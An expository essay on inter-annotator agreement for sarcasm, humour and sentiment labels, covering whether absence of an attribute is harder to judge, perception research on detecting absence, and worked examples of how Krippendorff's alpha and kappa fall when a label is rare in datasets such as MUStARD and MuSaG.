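On this account, the disagreement comes from the rating question and might not appear if people only labelled clips as sarcastic or not. Whether absence is also harder to perceive is a separate, psychological question. Liang and colleagues did not test their explanation, but they suggest that future studies ask annotators to explain the ratings they disagree on.

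"Absent" may also mean different things in different datasets. UR-FUNNY's labels depend on audience laughter, so its non-humorous clips can include jokes that got no laughs. For MOSEI, absence could mean neutral sentiment, but the paper names only humour and sarcasm as examples and does not say whether the comparison included the sentiment clips.

### What the paper leaves out

The paper does not report how many videos were in each group. The appendix of a companion paper, *Quantifying & Modeling Feature Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), reports the same 0.13 and −0.10 and describes a sample of 10 items per dataset, balanced between classes. That would mean about 15 videos in each group, or 10 if the comparison covered only humour and sarcasm (own calculation, assuming an even split). The companion paper's main text instead refers to 50 items per dataset, which would mean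 75 or 50 videos in each group.

The 0.23 gap in agreement is about one standard error if each group had 15 videos, so chance could easily have produced it. If each group had 75, the gap would be more than two standard errors (own calculation, treating alpha as an intraclass correlation with three ratings per video). The smaller sample is more likely because the two versions of the paper report matching figures.

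Liang and colleagues also give no confidence intervals. They do not say how they weighted a one-point difference against a five-point difference when calculating alpha, and they do not break down the results for redundancy and uniqueness by attribute.

Raw disagreement is also missing, and it can't be calculated from the alphas. An alpha of −0.10 means that annotators' ratings of the same video differed slightly more than shuffled ratings would have, but the average difference could be half a point or three points. Annotators' ratings may therefore have been just as close together on videos without the attribute as on videos with it.

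### Three different claims

"Agreement falls when the attribute is absent" can mean that alpha is lower on items without the attribute, that alpha is lower in collections where the attribute is rare, or that annotators give conflicting answers more often about items without it. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

The Carnegie Mellon study addresses only alpha on the items without the attribute, and only for synergy ratings. It was not designed to show what happens when an attribute is rare, since the released MUStARD is half sarcastic and the companion paper describes a balanced sample.

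Sarcasm was rare in the first batch of utterances that Castro and colleagues used for MUStARD. The two students who labelled the batch agreed on almost every utterance, but kappa was very low. A low agreement coefficient on data where sarcasm is rare therefore does not necessarily mean that annotators often disagree about when it is absent.

Testing whether people actually disagree more when the attribute is absent requires counting conflicting answers. Scott and colleagues publish counts that allow this for MuSaG, the German satire dataset. All three annotators agreed on 96 of the 120 statements labelled sarcastic (80%), but on only 59 of the 94 labelled non-sarcastic (63%). The 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 29 percentage points (own calculation, treating the statements as a random sample).

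This is better evidence than the two alphas, because it concerns sarcasm itself and involves no correction for chance. However, the majority vote of the same three annotators decided each statement's class, and they used "sarcastic" more often than "not sarcastic", which could explain part of the observed 17-point gap. Three people who labelled at random, but said "sarcastic" as often as these annotators did, would be unanimous on 31% of the statements with a sarcastic majority and 20% of the others (own calculation).

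The material may also have contributed. Scott and colleagues picked the statements by hand from shows known for sarcasm, looking for segments that seemed likely sarcastic or clearly non-sarcastic. A viewer who expects sarcasm from a satirical host may hear it in a sincere sentence that might have caused no disagreement on the evening news. A fairer test would use clips from ordinary conversation, labelled as sarcastic or not without the votes of the annotators whose agreement is being measured.

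## Whether absence is harder to judge than presence

A character unwraps a jumper and says "I love it". If she rolls her eyes, that one cue may be enough for an annotator to call the remark sarcastic. To call it sincere, the annotator has to find nothing suspicious in the words, the voice or the face. Annotators differ in how carefully they look and how much doubt they accept before answering "not sarcastic". Labels should therefore vary more on clips without sarcasm than on clips with it. If this argument is right, it applies to ordinary yes/no labels as well as to the synergy ratings behind the alphas of 0.13 and −0.10.

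### The argument from missing cues

A single cue probably seldom settles whether a speaker is being sarcastic. Rothermich and Pell, in *Introducing RISC* (2015), filmed amateur actors in short conversations and asked viewers afterwards how they had recognised sarcasm. Viewers most often mentioned a change in tone of voice (17 comments) or a facial expression (14). Five named exaggerated intonation, but two named a monotone. People also exaggerate when they are delighted, and some always speak in a monotone, so an annotator who notices either cue still has to judge whether it indicates sarcasm.

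Annotators can sometimes infer sincerity from evidence such as a delighted face or knowledge of what the speaker thinks, rather than from a lack of cues. About half the RISC scenes began with a character revealing their real opinion on the phone. Viewers recognised sincere remarks better in these scenes whatever the relationship between the characters, but they recognised sarcasm better only for some relationships. The scenes with and without a phone call also differed in other ways, such as which actors were visible.

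Differences in annotators' care and tolerance of doubt may matter little on sincere clips, because "not sarcastic" is the default answer. A careful annotator and one who notices nothing will both give it. *Similar Theory of Mind Deficits in Community Dwelling Older Adults* describes a video test, TASIT, in which some sincere and sarcastic scenes have identical dialogue. A viewer who misses the sarcasm takes the scene as sincere. Inattentive annotators will therefore disagree with careful ones about sarcastic clips, even though they agree about sincere ones.

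RISC allows a fairer test than MuSaG because the script, not the viewers' votes, determined whether a remark was sarcastic. The actors spoke the same positive sentences sincerely, sarcastically or as white lies. The 31 viewers judged 920 videos, choosing from "sincere", "sarcastic", "joking" and "white lie". They recognised about 90% of the sincere positive remarks and 77% of the sarcastic ones (own averages of published figures for men and women). If viewers erred independently and all videos were equally hard, two viewers would agree on whether a remark was sarcastic at least 81% of the time for the sincere remarks and 65% for the sarcastic ones (own calculation).

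This is the opposite of what the argument predicts. In iSarcasm, a collection of tweets labelled by their own writers, readers also made more errors on intended sarcasm (30%) than on other tweets (13%). The RISC figures partly reflect the actors' skill, since viewers can't recognise sarcasm that an actor failed to convey. Sincere remarks were also twice as common as sarcastic ones, so a guess of "sincere" was more likely to be right. But the gap remained, at 0.90 against 0.68, when Rothermich and Pell corrected for such biases and included sincere negative remarks.

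The high-threshold model from perception research helps show when the argument would hold. In this model, which Mazor (2025) discusses in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, people who detect a target answer "yes" and people who detect nothing guess. Suppose each annotator notices a decisive cue in 70% of sarcastic clips and in no sincere ones. When they notice no cue, a strict annotator still answers "sarcastic" 5% of the time, and a lenient one 35%. The table shows how often two annotators would disagree (own calculation with invented rates).

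| Clips | Two strict annotators | One strict, one lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Not sarcastic | 9.5% | 36.5% |
| Sarcastic, both notice the same cues | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| Sarcastic, each notices cues independently | 40.8% | 36.9% |

Annotators disagree more on the non-sarcastic clips only if they largely notice the same cues. If they notice cues independently, two strict annotators disagree far more on the sarcastic clips, and adding a lenient annotator only makes disagreement roughly equal across the two kinds of clip.

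People answer "yes" without clear evidence more readily in some tasks than in others. In *Paradoxical evidence weighting in confidence judgments for detection and discrimination*, ten people answered "yes" 59% of the time when asked whether a target was present, so "no" is not always the default. The satire in MuSaG may also have made its annotators readier to answer "yes".

### What the synergy question means for a sincere remark

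When someone says "Dinner's at seven" with an ordinary expression, one annotator may rate synergy 0 because the video changed nothing, while another may rate it 5 because the video ruled out sarcasm. Both ratings follow the Carnegie Mellon study's instruction, because "prediction" can mean the answer itself or an answer given with good reason. If the words alone leave a 20% chance of sarcasm and the video reduces it to 2%, the best answer is "not sarcastic" with or without the video, but the uncertainty falls from 0.72 to 0.14 bits (own calculation).

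On a sarcastic clip that depends on synergy, the two meanings usually lead to the same rating, because the words suggest sincerity and the combination suggests sarcasm, so both the answer and the certainty change. This can also happen on a sincere clip, for example when a friend delivers an apparent insult with obvious affection. But with most sincere remarks the first guess was right, and annotators have to decide for themselves whether confirming it counts.

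The formal theory gives the second annotator only partial support. Confirming a guess does count, because it reduces uncertainty. But what the video (X₁) adds to the words (X₂) about the label (Y) is

I(X₁; Y | X₂) = U₁ + S,

the video's unique contribution plus synergy. If the ordinary expression would have been convincing without the words, the gain belongs to uniqueness. A third annotator could therefore rate synergy 0 and the video's uniqueness 5.

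*Multimodal Fusion Interactions* also describes a way to calculate these quantities from ordinary labels, and the first annotator's interpretation fits that method better. Redundancy is high when the labels from the words, the video and both are close together, and synergy is high when both single-modality labels are far from the combined one. For the dinner remark, all three sarcasm ratings would be 0, so it counts as redundancy. The rating question includes no explanation of this rule.

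This kind of ambiguity also arises beyond absent attributes. In the questions about images, one annotator consistently gave the picture high uniqueness while the other two chose synergy, and alpha for synergy was −0.04. Some of this disagreement might go away if annotators were asked separately whether the video changed their answer and how much surer it made them. The study's relabelling scheme already comes close to this, because it records the new label and the new confidence separately.

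### Experiments on judging absence

Psychologists have studied absence with much simpler material. Mazor, Friston and Fleming (2020), in *Distinct neural contributions to metacognition for detecting, but not discriminating visual stimuli*, asked 35 people whether a patch of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. Participants answered "yes" about half the time and were right on 75% of trials. They gave the highest confidence rating after 46% of their "yes" answers but only 26% of their "no" answers. "No" answers also took slightly longer than "yes" answers (896 milliseconds against 850), and participants' confidence in them was a poorer guide to whether they were correct.

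Mazor's explanation is that people usually have no direct evidence of absence and must rely on the belief that they would have noticed the target. A shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, can conclude that the shop has none only if their nose is working. In memory experiments that Mazor reviews, Strack and colleagues led some participants to believe that common words were easier to remember than rare ones. These participants were then more likely to say that a common word had not been on the list they studied, presumably because they thought they would have remembered it. An annotator who is confident in their ability to detect sarcasm might similarly be quicker to answer "not sarcastic".

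Lower confidence does not in itself reduce agreement, since two people can both answer "no" hesitantly. Given the same evidence, their labels differ only if one needs less of it to answer "yes". Mazor argues that this threshold affects accuracy more when the target is absent, but whether it does depends on where the threshold lies. In one of Mazor's simulations, the evidence averages 0 when the target is absent and 3 when it is present, and varies more when it is present. Two people with thresholds of 1 and 1.5 would disagree on 9% of trials without a target and 7% of trials with one (own calculation, assuming both receive the same evidence). With stricter thresholds of 1.5 and 2, they would disagree on 4% and 10%. Annotators who are reluctant to say "sarcastic" would therefore disagree more on the sarcastic clips than on the others.

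Visual search experiments measure how long people look for a target among similar objects before they give up and answer "absent". In *Satisfaction of search*, participants searched for 12.9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds, which is consistent with large differences between people.

Experience affects when people give up searching. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022) controlled how long participants took to find each target by secretly introducing it close to where they were looking. The average time to find targets influenced how long participants searched before answering "absent". An annotator whose first clips contain blatant sarcasm might likewise stop looking sooner than one who started with deadpan remarks.

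People don't always match their effort to the difficulty of a search. In the *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2023 Meeting*, Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues had people look for a line at a particular angle among hundreds of others. They measured how much accuracy dropped when the display lasted only 200 milliseconds, which indicates how much a longer search helps. This drop did not predict how much longer participants searched when they had unlimited time.

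Stopping a search early mainly causes errors when there is a target to miss. *How did I miss that?* reports that people who search for easy and hard targets together miss a relatively high proportion of the hard ones, possibly because they learn from the easy ones to give up sooner. In *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, 26 people counted targets. Their accuracy was close to 100% when there were none and fell to about 80% as the number rose, although counting several targets is also harder in itself. These results suggest that annotators would disagree more about subtle sarcasm than about plain sincerity.

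*Mechanisms of object recognition* describes the feature-positive effect, in which pigeons learn faster when the presence of a feature signals a reward than when its absence does. The proposed explanation is that they have to learn to respond to rewarded pictures before they can learn to hold back from others. This first step is faster when the rewarded pictures share the feature, because otherwise the pigeons have to learn each background separately. MUStARD's annotators began with easy examples of explicit sarcasm, which may have taught them more about recognising sarcasm than about ruling it out. But they already knew what sarcasm was, so the parallel with untrained pigeons is loose.

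### From simple stimuli to sarcasm

The most useful evidence on how far these results extend comes from Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*. They tested whether the advantage for presence also occurs when two stimuli differ only in a feature, or in whether they fit people's expectations. Each experiment had 105 to 134 participants, who saw one of two stimuli very briefly, said which it was and rated their confidence. The table shows how much more confident and faster they were when reporting the first stimulus in each pair.

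| Stimuli | Extra confidence (0–1 scale) | Faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Grating or only noise | 0.20 | 124 ms |
| Q or O | 0.11 | 37 ms |
| C or O | 0.05 | No reliable difference |
| Tilted or vertical line | 0.12 | 68 ms |
| Curved or straight line | 0.12 | 51 ms |
| Upward- or downward-tilted cube | 0.00 | No reliable difference |
| Flipped or normal N | −0.04 | 30 ms slower |

People were more confident when a visual feature, such as the extra stroke in a Q, was present than when it was absent. This difference disappeared for the cubes, where the upward tilt is unexpected, and reversed for the flipped N.

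Sarcasm can have a visible marker, such as an eye-roll, which is comparable to the stroke in a Q. But if sincerity is the default, as Rothermich and Pell suggest, sarcasm is also a departure from what people expect, and the flat compliment from MUStARD has no added feature to find. The advantage for presence is therefore more likely to carry over to sarcasm with an obvious marker than to sarcasm that depends on a mismatch.

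The experiments also measured confidence, speed and accuracy, not agreement between people. The researchers knew whether a grating was present, whereas a sitcom remark can reasonably be read either way. Search times are less relevant to a clip that ends after a few seconds, particularly in MuSaG, where annotators played each statement once and decided immediately.

### Neutral sentiment

Sentiment offers another test, because "neutral" can mean that no sentiment is present. The best evidence for each class comes from text. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, analysed 1.6 million tweets in 13 European languages that annotators had labelled negative, neutral or positive. Some tweets were labelled twice, either by different people or by the same person at different times.

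Agreement on a label can be measured as the share of its uses that the other annotator matched. Mozetič and colleagues publish raw agreement and the average of this share for negative and positive. The share for neutral can be estimated from these two figures, and the table gives the results for four of their collections (own calculation). The estimates assume that agreement is equal for negative and positive, and that the tweets labelled twice have the same mix of labels as the whole collection.

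| Tweets | Share neutral | Agreement on neutral | Average for negative and positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 27% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Slovenian | 45% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| English | 46% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| About Dow Jones stocks | 68% | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Annotators do not consistently agree less on neutral than on other labels. Agreement on neutral tends to be higher where the label is common, partly because common labels match more often by chance. After subtracting this chance agreement and rescaling, agreement on neutral is lower than on other labels in the Polish and English tweets but higher in the stock tweets (own calculation).

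Most disagreements involve the neutral label. When two people labelled the same English tweet, they disagreed 32.5% of the time, but only 3.4% of the tweets received one negative and one positive label. About nine in ten disagreements were therefore between neutral and another label, compared with 77% if the labels had been shuffled (own calculation). Annotators who labelled the same English tweet twice changed their answer 22% of the time, also mostly to or from neutral.

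Mozetič and colleagues estimate that, across the collections, distinguishing neutral from negative was 27% harder than distinguishing negative from positive, and distinguishing neutral from positive was 35% harder. They conclude that people perceive the three labels as ordered. That ordering is enough to explain the result, because adjacent points on a scale are easier to confuse than its ends. To show that the absence of sentiment is itself harder to judge, a study would have to find more confusion between neutral and slightly positive than between slightly and strongly positive.

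Annotators may also use "neutral" when sentiment is mixed or unclear, as well as when it is absent. A statement of a film's running time expresses no sentiment. A reviewer who loves the acting and hates the plot expresses both positive and negative sentiment, which an annotator may average to neutral. If a remark is mumbled, the annotator may be unable to tell what sentiment it expresses. Under the guidelines for *AsanteTwiSenti*, a collection of Ghanaian tweets, annotators use "neutral" for any text they can't identify as positive or negative, so the label covers mixed and unclear cases as well as truly neutral ones.

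Some projects label items neutral when annotators disagree. In *Advancing sentiment analysis for low-resourced african languages using pre-trained language models*, three annotators checked each tweet, and if no two agreed, its gold label became "neutral". This rule put the most disputed tweets in the neutral class, so agreement would be lower there than in the other classes.

If annotators could give a separate answer for each of these cases, their labels would show which ones they disagree about. The codebook in *Large language models identify immigration attitudes in online discourse regardless of language* distinguishes "neutral" from "unrelated", so a tweet on another subject does not count as a balanced view of immigration. MOSI's annotators could choose "uncertain" instead of 0, but they could still give a 0 to both a clip with mixed sentiment and a clip with none.

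## How Krippendorff's alpha behaves when a label is rare

If two annotators disagree about one clip in twenty in each of two collections, alpha can be 0.90 for the collection where sarcasm is common and about zero for the one where it is rare. Some of the low agreement that researchers report for rare attributes therefore comes from how alpha is calculated, regardless of how hard it is to judge that an attribute is absent.

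### Computing alpha by hand

Written as a formula, Krippendorff's alpha is

alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Observed disagreement, Dₒ, is how often two labels for the same clip differ. Expected disagreement, Dₑ, is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all the labels among the clips. Krippendorff describes it as the disagreement expected when labelling is "attributable to chance rather than to the properties of these units".

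Here is an invented example in which three annotators label six clips for sarcasm and C skips the last one.

| Clip | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes |
| 6 | no | no | (missing) |

Krippendorff's method counts pairs of these labels, instead of clips, in a coincidence table. It counts every pair within a clip twice, once in each direction. It then divides each clip's pair counts by one less than the clip's number of labels, so that every label has the same weight.

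Clip 1 has six yes–yes pairs. Divided by two, they add 3 to the yes–yes cell. Clip 2 adds 1 to yes–yes, 1 to yes–no and 1 to no–yes. Clip 6 has only two labels and so two no–no pairs, which we divide by one, adding 2 to the no–no cell. The full table is:

| | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **No** | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | 6 | 11 | 17 |

Observed disagreement is 4/17 = 0.235, where 17 is the total number of labels. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the 17, without replacement, differ, which is (6 × 11 + 11 × 6) / (17 × 16) = 0.485. Alpha is 1 − 0.235/0.485 = 0.515.

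A missing label removes only the pairs it would have formed. If B had also skipped clip 6, A's label would have had nothing to pair with and would have dropped out of the calculation. In a set this small, one label can still change alpha a lot. Alpha would have been 0.53 if C had answered "no" on clip 6, and 0.34 if C had answered "yes".

In Krippendorff's yes/no example, two observers, Meg and Owen, agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095. Of their 20 labels, 14 are "no" and 6 are "yes", so randomly paired labels would differ 44% of the time, only slightly more than the 40% observed.

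### The same disagreement at different prevalences

In a large collection, taking one label out of the pool barely changes what is left. If a share p of all labels is "sarcastic", two randomly drawn labels differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the formula becomes

alpha = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p)),

where D is the observed rate of disagreement. This is also Scott's pi. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, cite a result by the statistician Kilem Gwet that, for two annotators and n items, alpha exceeds pi by (1 − pi)/(2n). They object that alpha therefore rewards small samples. For Meg and Owen's ten items, half of the 0.095 comes from this difference, but with a thousand clips it is at most about 0.001.

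The table shows alpha for two annotators who disagree on 50 of 1,000 clips and use "sarcastic" as often as each other (own calculation). Raw agreement is 95% in every row.

| Labels that are "sarcastic" | Both say "sarcastic" | Both say "not sarcastic" | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 475 | 50% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 75 | 875 | 18% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 25 | 925 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
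| 2.5% | 0 | 950 | 4.9% | −0.03 |

As the label becomes rarer, shuffled labels disagree less often, so the same 50 disagreements are a larger fraction of the number expected by chance. The share of A's sarcastic labels that B confirms also falls, from 95% at a prevalence of 50% to 75% at 10%, 50% at 5% and zero at 2.5%.

When a label is rare, alpha can't fall far below zero. If two annotators each apply the label to a proportion p of the clips, but never to the same clip, alpha is −p/(1 − p), which is about −0.03 when p is 2.5%. A value just below zero can therefore mean that the annotators never agreed on a positive.

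In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), pairs of instructors at the Technical University of Darmstadt independently graded students' research proposals and the reviews students wrote of each other's proposals. For the "additional points" group of criteria, agreement was 0.98 for both reviews and proposals, but alpha was −0.01 for reviews and 0.32 for proposals.

If two graders disagreed on 2% of items and never both said "yes", a yes/no criterion would also have an alpha of −0.01 (own calculation, assuming they said "yes" equally often). The comparison is rough because the published figures average two criteria and use an agreement measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

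Skewed grades can also change which criteria seem most reliable. Instructors agreed less on the methodology of proposals than on the language of reviews (0.62 against 0.93), but alpha was higher for methodology (0.18 against 0.09). Zyska and colleagues point out that more than 90% of grades were the same on several criteria, and they consider the agreement figure more informative than alpha in such cases. That figure shows that two instructors would seldom grade a review differently, but it can't show whether they would recognise the same unusual review, because there were so few.

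### MUStARD's two batches

MUStARD, the collection of sitcom clips, shows the effect of prevalence on a larger scale. Castro and colleagues took its first batch from eight seasons of *The Big Bang Theory*, using software that detects audience laughter to choose the cuts. The two students labelled the clips four at a time, with a transcript beside each video.

For these 5,884 clips, the share that both students called non-sarcastic (98%) and Cohen's kappa (0.1463) are enough to reconstruct the full table, if we take the 98% as exact and assume that both used "sarcastic" equally often (own calculation). Let q be the share of clips that each student called sarcastic, and b the share that one called sarcastic and the other did not. At least one student called 2% of the clips sarcastic, so

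q + b = 0.02.

With equal label frequencies, kappa is the same as Scott's pi, and

1 − b / (q(1 − q)) = 0.1463.

The solution is q = 1.08% and b = 0.92%, which gives this table:

| | B: sarcastic | B: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: sarcastic** | 10 | 54 | 64 |
| **A: not sarcastic** | 54 | 5,766 | 5,820 |
| **Total** | 64 | 5,820 | 5,884 |

At the published 98% agreement, the students disagreed on 108 clips, but that percentage is presumably rounded. If the exact figure was between 97.5% and 98.5%, they disagreed on 81 to 135 clips and both labelled 7 to 13 clips positive.

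The students then discussed 20 disagreements, and kappa rose to 0.2326. Settling those disagreements could explain the whole rise. If the students had agreed that four of the clips were sarcastic and sixteen were not, and changed nothing else, kappa would have risen to 0.234 (own calculation from the reconstructed table). The increase therefore doesn't show that they got better at labelling the other clips.

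For the second batch of 624 clips, Castro and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "Chandler sarcasm" and "Sarcasm 101", and added about 400 clips from an existing collection of *Friends* scenes to supply non-sarcastic examples.

Sarcastic clips made up an estimated 36% to 54% of the second batch (own calculation, assuming that the relabelling found no new sarcastic clips). The final count across both batches was 345. The first batch contributed at least the 10 clips that both students called sarcastic, and at most 118 if the third annotator settled every dispute in favour of sarcasm. That leaves between 227 and 335 in the second batch.

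If the students used "sarcastic" about that often, the batch's kappa of 0.5877 means they disagreed on roughly one clip in five. Raw agreement would then have fallen from 98% in the first batch to about 80%, even though kappa was four times as high.

### Rarity or poor judgement

A simple model helps separate the effect of prevalence from that of the annotators' ability. Suppose two annotators label a set of clips, and a share π of the clips is truly sarcastic (this π is not Scott's pi). Each annotator labels a sarcastic clip "sarcastic" with probability s, the sensitivity, and any other clip "not sarcastic" with probability c, the specificity. Both annotators have the same s and c, and their errors are independent.

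Each annotator then calls a share P of the clips sarcastic, made up of the sarcastic clips they recognise and their false alarms:

P = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

Both annotators call the same clip sarcastic with probability πs² + (1 − π)(1 − c)². If their labels were unrelated to the clips, this probability would be P². Kappa is the amount by which the actual probability exceeds P², divided by the largest possible excess, P − P² = P(1 − P).

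The excess has a simple form. An annotator's chance of saying "sarcastic" is s on a share π of the clips and 1 − c on the rest, and the excess is the variance of that chance across clips. When a quantity takes only two values, its variance is the product of their shares times the squared difference between them. The difference here is s − (1 − c) = s + c − 1, so

kappa = π(1 − π)(s + c − 1)² / (P(1 − P)).

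*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) varies prevalence in this way while holding sensitivity and specificity fixed, both at 95% in one scenario. Two such annotators agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of clips whatever the prevalence, but kappa falls from 0.81 when half the clips are sarcastic to 0.45 when 5% are and 0.14 when 1% are (own calculation).

When sarcasm is rare, almost all clips are non-sarcastic, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more "sarcastic" labels than the real sarcasm does. Independent false alarms seldom fall on the same clip, so the annotators mostly label different clips as sarcastic.

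But poor judgement could produce the same kappa. The table below compares two hypothetical pairs of annotators on a batch the size of MUStARD's first (own calculation from the model). The attentive pair recognises 80% of sarcastic clips with a specificity of 0.991, while the inattentive pair recognises 57% with a specificity of 0.992.

| | Attentive pair | Inattentive pair |
|---|---|---|
| Truly sarcastic clips | 15 (0.25%) | 29 (0.5%) |
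| Recognised by each annotator | 12 | 17 |
| False alarms by each annotator | 53 | 47 |
| Called sarcastic by both | 10 | 10 |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Kappa if 15% of clips were sarcastic | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Kappa if 50% of clips were sarcastic | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Either pair of annotators would produce almost exactly the reconstructed MUStARD table. On material with more sarcasm, their results would differ greatly, and the inattentive pair's kappa could not exceed about 0.48 at any prevalence. We therefore can't tell from kappa alone whether it is low because sarcasm is rare or because the annotators often miss it.

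Adding raw agreement and the share of "sarcastic" labels doesn't solve this, because the model has three unknowns (π, s and c) and two annotators who use the label equally often provide only two independent figures: how often each says "sarcastic" and how often both do. A third annotator with the same error rates would add another figure, how often all three say "sarcastic", which is in principle enough. MUStARD's third annotator judged only the disputed clips, so the dataset doesn't provide this figure.

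MUStARD's two kappas could arise without any change in the students' ability between batches. For a single pair of annotators with a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.991, the formula gives a kappa of 0.14 when 0.28% of clips are sarcastic and 0.59 when 52% are (own calculation).

But it may well have changed with practice, and clips that people post online as examples of sarcasm are probably easier to recognise than an average line of dialogue. The model's assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, because annotators without sound tended to miss the same laughs in the laughter experiment by Vargas-Quiros and colleagues. Shared errors raise kappa above the formula's prediction, so annotators with a given kappa may be less accurate than the model implies.

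### Few positives, unstable figures

When a label is rare, kappa and alpha depend on a handful of clips. The 95% interval around MUStARD's first kappa of 0.146 runs from about 0.06 to 0.23, and the interval for the second batch runs from about 0.52 to 0.65 (own calculations, treating each batch as a random sample). The second interval is narrower, even though that batch had about a ninth as many clips, because the annotators agreed on only ten sarcastic clips in the first batch.

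Researchers often check agreement by having two people label only a sample of a dataset. If Castro and colleagues had done this with 200 random clips from the first batch, there is about a 71% chance that the sample would have included none of the ten shared positives. In that case, alpha would almost always be zero or slightly negative, despite raw agreement of about 98% (own calculation from the reconstructed table).

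A single item can also change alpha substantially when no label is rare but the dataset is small. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, analyses an example with twelve items and four annotators, in which all four gave different labels to one item. Alpha is 0.74 (95% interval 0.46 to 1.00) and would be 0.86 without that item.

Hughes estimates the interval by repeatedly drawing items at random, with replacement, and recalculating the observed disagreement while keeping the expected disagreement fixed. Hughes reports that this worked well in simulations, whereas 95% intervals from a method Krippendorff recommends could be so narrow that they contained the true value only 74% of the time.

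For a rare label, though, keeping the expected disagreement fixed can widen the interval. A random sample with more disputed clips also contains more "sarcastic" labels, so expected disagreement rises along with observed disagreement. If expected disagreement is held fixed, the interval for MUStARD's first batch widens to between −0.01 and 0.31, which includes zero (own calculation). A paper that reports an interval for a rare label should therefore state how it was calculated.

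### The dispute over the paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other, as in MUStARD's first batch. It can also be higher when annotators differ in how often they use a label.

Suppose two annotators agree on 60 of 100 clips. If each labels 70 clips "sarcastic", kappa is 0.05. If one labels 90 clips "sarcastic" and the other 50, kappa is 0.20 (own calculation). Alpha is 0.05 in both cases, because it pools the labels and 140 of the 200 are "sarcastic" either way. Therefore, only the prevalence paradox applies to alpha.

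Zhao, Liu and Deng (2016) add to this list in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, which examines 22 measures of agreement and describes 13 paradoxes and nine other "abnormalities". According to *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), complaints have become more frequent since 2013, but alpha still dominates communication research and Cohen's kappa still dominates other fields.

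The critics' main objection is that coefficients like alpha are calculated as though annotators guessed deliberately and as much as possible, when real annotators guess only if they can't tell. The students who labelled *The Big Bang Theory* presumably called most clips non-sarcastic because they heard no sarcasm in them. Yet under the baseline, almost all of their raw agreement counts as chance.

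Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested this objection in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, using a task with known answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, with two to eight possible answers. The researchers grouped the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each, varying how hard the bars were to tell apart and how unevenly the correct answers were distributed.

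They estimated chance agreement from mistakes. Two people who guess between the two longest bars will agree on the wrong one as often as on the right one, so chance agreement is twice the rate at which pairs agree on a wrong answer. Subtracting it from raw agreement gives what the study calls true reliability. These are the averages:

| Distribution of correct answers | Raw agreement | True reliability | Alpha |
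|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 75:25 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 99:1 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.05 |

The uneven distribution hardly affected how often people agreed or how often they were right, but alpha fell almost to zero. Across all sessions, raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, while alpha explained 31%.

Alpha's baseline also moved in the wrong direction as the task became harder. People guessed more, so actual chance agreement rose from 0.02 for the easiest bars to 0.38 for the hardest, but the baseline fell from 0.63 to 0.51. This is probably because guessing spreads the labels more evenly, which lowers the agreement expected from shuffled labels. Feng and Zhao conclude that the baseline measures how skewed the labels are, not how much people guess.

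Krippendorff defends alpha with a different idea of reliability, in which the baseline is the agreement we would see if the labels carried no information about the clips, not a description of how annotators behave. This baseline is high when nearly every label is the same. Labels that hardly vary can't show whether annotators can tell the categories apart.

If one of the two MUStARD students had marked every clip "not sarcastic", raw agreement in the reconstructed table would have risen from 98.2% to 98.9%, but kappa would have fallen to zero (own calculation). If both students had done so, raw agreement would have been 100%, but alpha would have been undefined, because it divides by expected disagreement, which is zero when only one label is used.

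In *A Call for Standardization in Content Analysis Reliability*, Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2004) replied to a version of this argument about their own data, in which several attributes hardly varied. Krippendorff had warned that such labels might be produced by "broken instruments or by coders who fell asleep". The researchers had done the labelling themselves, so they knew that the coders had been alert, and they were confident that the attributes really were rare.

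They may have been right, but readers can't check this from the labels. The coders also co-wrote the study, and Krippendorff warns that people with a stake in the results can inflate agreement. Lombard and colleagues asked for more specific guidance on how to assess reliability when labels hardly vary.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by reliability. In the bar experiment, true reliability is the rate at which two people agree for good reason on the items they saw. When 99% of the correct answers are the same, a session of 100 pairs contains about one exception, so missing it barely changes that rate. The experiment shows that alpha estimates the rate poorly, but not that the people could find the exceptions, which is what Krippendorff wants a reliability coefficient to reflect.

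*How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?* (Quarfoot and Levine, 2016) gives an invented example in which three teams of three people each estimate how many years of experience seven pilots have. One team sees mostly beginners, and 20 of its 21 ratings are "1", with a single "2". Its alpha is exactly 0 (own calculation). Another team disagrees about all seven pilots but has the highest alpha of the three.

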